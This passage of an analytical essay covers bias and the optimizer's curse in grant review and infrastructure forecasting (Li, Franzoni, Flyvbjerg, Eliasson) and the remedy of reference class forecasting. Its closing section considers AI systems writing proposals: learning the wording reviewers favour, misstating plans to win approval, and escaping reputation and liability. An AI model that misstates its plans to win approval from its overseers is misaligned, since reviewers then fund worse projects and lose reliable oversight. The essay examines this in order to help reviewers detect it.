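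Applicants don't always gain by avoiding experts, however. The published version of the same study, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), finds that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The draft explains how Li separated expertise from bias. An applicant counted as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Li compared applicants who were close to the same number of committee members but to different numbers of "permanent" members, who serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones. To judge the unfunded applications too, Li looked for papers that the applicants published soon afterwards on the same topic. This was possible because NIH expected such thorough preliminary results that many applicants had nearly finished the research before they applied.

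In the draft, each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as if the application's quality had improved by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees with close members were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones, and this slightly outweighed the bias. Excluding close reviewers would have lowered the average quality of the funded projects by about 3 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Quality here means later citations, which may also favour well-connected applicants.

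Closeness thus lowered scores at the medical school and raised the chance of funding at NIH. The medical school hid the applicants' names and kept the reviewers apart, while NIH reviewers knew who had applied and discussed the applications as a group. Li's measure also identifies people whose work the reviewer had already found worth citing. An expert may mostly see the faults in an anonymous text, but may be kinder to a colleague or more eager to see the field funded.

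*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) matched 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, with the publications and citations that followed over at least five years. Reviewers' scores predicted how well funded projects did only when the reviewers knew the specific subject. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over the decision but predicted outcomes no better.

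The experts' low scores were generally accurate, but the proposals they liked best often disappointed. The optimizer's curse predicts some disappointment after any very high score, but it also predicts that very low scores will be too low, and Franzoni and colleagues found little sign of that. They could observe results only for funded proposals and had to correct for this statistically. They suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own field, or may promote it on purpose, but they tested neither explanation.

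Outsiders are most likely to be misled by faults that only a specialist would notice, while insiders are most likely to be misled by the promise of work in an area they favour. If the hospital asks a billing specialist to read the migration plan, it should give more weight to the specialist's objections than to their praise.

### What a penalty on new ideas costs

Boudreau and colleagues also measured how new each proposal was to the whole of medicine by counting pairs of its keywords that had never appeared together in a published paper. Scores rose slightly with a little novelty, then dropped sharply for the most novel fifth of proposals. Across the full range, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, but they controlled for the topic, the applicant's record and features such as the number of references.

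Reviewers gave unfamiliar proposals higher scores when the work was routine in another field, but lower scores when it was new to everyone. Experts marked down the most novel proposals about as much as outsiders did. This penalty isn't universal. In the Stanford study of AI research ideas, the proposals that reviewers found more novel also got higher overall scores before anyone carried them out.

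Nobody knows whether the novel medical proposals deserved their low scores, because Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of how good they really were. But the earlier model can show what such a penalty does. Suppose a reviewer judges new plans with large errors (s = 2) and approves any plan that scores at least 1. Now subtract 2 from every new plan's score:

| New plans | Approved without the penalty | Approved with the penalty |
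|---|---|---|
| Worse than average (value below 0) | 20% | 3% |
| Very good (value of 1 or more) | 60% | 24% |
| Average value of approved plans | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The penalty keeps out most of the bad plans, but also more than half of the very good ones that would otherwise have got through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad plan would do and how much benefit a missed good one would have brought. A hospital that can't risk a failed migration might gladly accept the trade-off, but a research funder that can tolerate many failures for the sake of one discovery probably shouldn't.

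The case for a penalty is stronger when planners write to get their plans approved. If every planner with a new plan raises its score by 2 this way, the penalty cancels the increase, and the approval rates return to 20 and 60 per cent. However, an honest planner who didn't raise the score of a new plan would still lose 2 points because of what the others do.

### Deception or selection in infrastructure

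Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, has argued since the early 2000s that forecasts for roads, railways and bridges are systematically too favourable. By his figures, cost overruns of about 50 per cent after inflation are common in major infrastructure, and overruns above 100 per cent are not unusual. Demand also tends to fall short. In one group of rail projects, a quarter had at least 70 per cent fewer passengers than forecast.

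Flyvbjerg attributes much of the error in project forecasts to promoters who misstate them to get their projects chosen. Suppose a railway would cost 150 million and bring benefits of 120 million, but its promoter forecasts a cost of 100 million and benefits of 160 million. Each million spent then appears to bring benefits of 1.6 million. An honest rival with a cost of 100 million and benefits of 130 million loses because it offers only 1.3 million for each million spent. A government that funds the projects with the highest forecast ratios of benefits to costs would therefore tend to pick those with the most misstated forecasts. Flyvbjerg's main statistical argument is that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, while the recorded errors fall mostly on one side.

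Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that this argument doesn't work. The records cover only the projects that went ahead, so the optimizer's curse would bias their errors in one direction even if the forecasts for all candidate projects were right on average. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that this happens under very general conditions, which require only that the forecast has some influence on the choice.

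They also prove that a stricter standard increases the overestimate but still improves the choice. In the earlier model with s = 1, a government that approves the best-looking half of its candidates gets projects that are 0.56 better than average and overestimates them by 0.56. If it approves only the best-looking tenth, both figures rise to 1.24. Eliasson and Fosgerau reach a similar conclusion from simulations with 461 road and rail projects that competed for places in a Swedish investment plan, where choosing by the ratio of benefits to costs did much better than choosing at random, even when the forecasts were very noisy.

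Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception by promoters, and argue only that overruns in completed projects can't prove it. Their own test doesn't settle whether there was deception either. If selection is at work and the errors simply add to the payoff, projects that turn out well should have smaller overestimates than projects that turn out badly. But the same pattern would appear if promoters with weak projects exaggerated most.

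Other data could separate the explanations. There are three to consider, because a promoter may also be sincerely too optimistic:

| Comparison | Honest, unbiased forecasts | Sincere optimism | Misstated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and outcomes for projects that a lottery picked from the competitors | Errors average zero | Too favourable | Too favourable |
| The promoter's forecast and an independent one for every candidate | No difference on average | Promoter's is more favourable | Promoter's is more favourable |
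| The promoter's private forecast and the submitted one | The same | The same | Submitted one is more favourable |

The first comparison removes selection, provided the promoters expected an ordinary competition when they made their forecasts. The second doesn't require anyone to build the rejected projects. The third comes closest to measuring exploitability, since it compares what a planner believes with what it writes to win. Eliasson and Fosgerau had forecasts but no outcomes for projects that were never built, so they had to simulate the errors.

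### When approval becomes irreversible

The size of an overrun also depends on which forecast one starts from. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, cites average overruns of 8 per cent for Norwegian roads and 135 per cent for road projects that American development aid had funded. He then follows 292 Swedish projects through the national investment plans that started between 2010 and 2022. (Eliasson also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which drafts these plans.)

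Most of the increase came before construction. Projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next became 28 per cent more expensive on average, after adjustment for rising construction costs. The average increase from the final go-ahead to completion was only 7 per cent. Many projects' estimates hardly changed, but a minority of projects became far more expensive.

A Swedish project needs separate approval at three stages, and the government can drop it at any of them. But the government usually drops only a few projects at each revision of the plan, and often none, even when costs have risen a great deal. In practice, then, the government decides at the first approval, which rests on the roughest estimate. A 7 per cent overrun makes the final decision look well informed, although the government had already chosen the project by then.

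On paper, such a plan is highly reversible. The earlier calculation of the value of reversibility assumed that the hospital would reverse the plan once a fault appeared. In Sweden, the bad news arrived in time to cancel the projects, but they usually went ahead anyway. Eliasson blames political incentives, a general reluctance to cancel work that has begun, and housing and industry plans that already depend on the new road or railway.

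He adds that early commitment encourages the behaviour Flyvbjerg describes. People who benefit from a project have a reason to understate its cost at the start, because a correction will come too late to stop it. Landowners and local authorities can also demand more for their cooperation once they know the project will go ahead. A committee that approves a migration in stages should therefore decide in advance what would make it stop the migration, and check how often it has stopped a project before.

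### Forecasting from similar past projects

Flyvbjerg's best-known remedy is *reference class forecasting*. The reviewer finds similar completed projects, looks at how far they overran, and raises the new plan's estimate accordingly, instead of judging the plan's details. The UK's Department for Transport uses the method.

Suppose ten comparable hospitals have changed their records systems, with cost overruns of 0, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 70 and 150 per cent. The average is 36 per cent, so a vendor's estimate of 10 million dollars becomes 13.6 million. To cover eight cases out of ten, the committee needs 14 million. It doesn't have to find the error in the vendor's plan or decide whether the vendor is dishonest, because the past overruns already include the effects of selection, optimism and misstatement. The correction works as long as those effects stay about as strong as they were.

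Some evidence suggests that such methods help. Eliasson cites one study in which cost overruns in the UK fell after reference class forecasting was introduced. He also cites research from Norway, where outside experts check early cost estimates and overruns fell steeply. Neither result shows whether the original forecasts were dishonest, because an outside check can reduce honest errors as well as expose misstatements. Smaller errors also reduce the bias that comes from choosing the plans with the most favourable estimates.

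Reducing overruns also does not necessarily lead to better choices. Adding 25 per cent to every cost estimate makes budgets more realistic but, like any equal discount, does not change how the projects rank. Separate corrections for different kinds of project can change the ranking. Suppose a railway has benefits of 130, a road has benefits of 120, and each is forecast to cost 100. If railways typically overrun by 40 per cent and roads by 10 per cent, the road becomes the better project, because its expected cost is 110, while the railway's is 140, more than its benefits.

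Even then, the correction treats every railway alike. In the invented hospital example, seven of the ten migrations overran by no more than 30 per cent and one overran by 150. Adding 36 per cent to every new plan corrects the average but doesn't show which plan will overrun badly. Eliasson objects to general corrections in Sweden for the same reason, since a few projects there account for much of the increase. A generous budget can also weaken the incentive to control costs. Eliasson offers this as a possible explanation for the findings of an Italian study, in which public authorities overestimated how much money they needed and large overruns still occurred during construction.

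New plans are the hardest to correct in this way. If no hospital has used a language model to turn doctors' notes into coded entries, the committee has no record of how such projects turn out. It can use a broader group, such as all hospital software projects, but the broader the group, the less relevant its record is to this plan. The planner can also dispute the choice of group. A vendor can describe the work as routine data conversion, which has a good record, or insist that its method is too new for any comparison. The committee should choose the group itself, preferably before it sees the vendor's estimate.

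Lin and colleagues could build up such a record in the LM2LM experiment by testing new suggestions as they went, but a government can't build thirty trial railways to do the same.

### When an AI system writes the proposals

Most of what Hu and Ma measured doesn't apply to an AI planner that submits only text, because it has no face or voice. But they also found that founders who used more warm words got funding more often, and that those who used more negative words, or talked more about their own ability, got it less often. This evidence is weak, since a combined index of wording had no effect. Still, training on thousands of approvals could teach a model any preference the reviewers have, whereas a founder makes only a few pitches and has to guess which words work.

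The cost of making a proposal is a bigger difference. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that the traffic forecast for a very large transport project can cost several hundred thousand euros. Sponsors don't spend that much on every idea, so they drop many weak ones before a reviewer sees them. The NIH applicants who had nearly finished their research also supplied evidence that was expensive to fake. A language model can write the text of a proposal for little money, but the soil survey and the laboratory work cost almost as much as before. Reviewers who want cost to keep discouraging weak proposals can ask for the survey or the laboratory records and give less credit for a thorough text.

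Because text now takes little effort to produce, one planner can also write all of the competing proposals. If ten vendors use the same model, the same misleading phrase or omission may appear in all ten plans. The ranking may not change, but the committee will still overrate the winner relative to keeping the old system, and comparing the plans won't reveal the problem.

Reputation could restrain an AI planner more than a human one if outcomes arrive soon, but hardly at all if they take years. A railway promoter may complete only a few projects in a career, too few to show a pattern. A model can write thousands of plans, and if they are for short experiments or software changes, reviewers can soon work out how much it overestimates each kind of plan. They would then have a reference class for the planner as well as for the plan. This method fails for a ten-year project, because developers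 will have replaced the model many times before anyone knows the outcome, and its successors may exaggerate more or about different things.

Liability also works differently when the planner is an AI system. A court can make a vendor pay for a failed migration, and a funder can refuse a dishonest applicant's next proposal, but an AI system has no money to lose. The vendor that submits the system's plan can still be liable, but this gives it a reason to check the plan only if it expects somebody to notice a failure and trace it back. With credence goods, whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after purchase, nobody may notice. Developers could instead penalise the model in training when its plans turn out badly, but for slow projects they would have to train it on the outcomes of plans that earlier models or people wrote.
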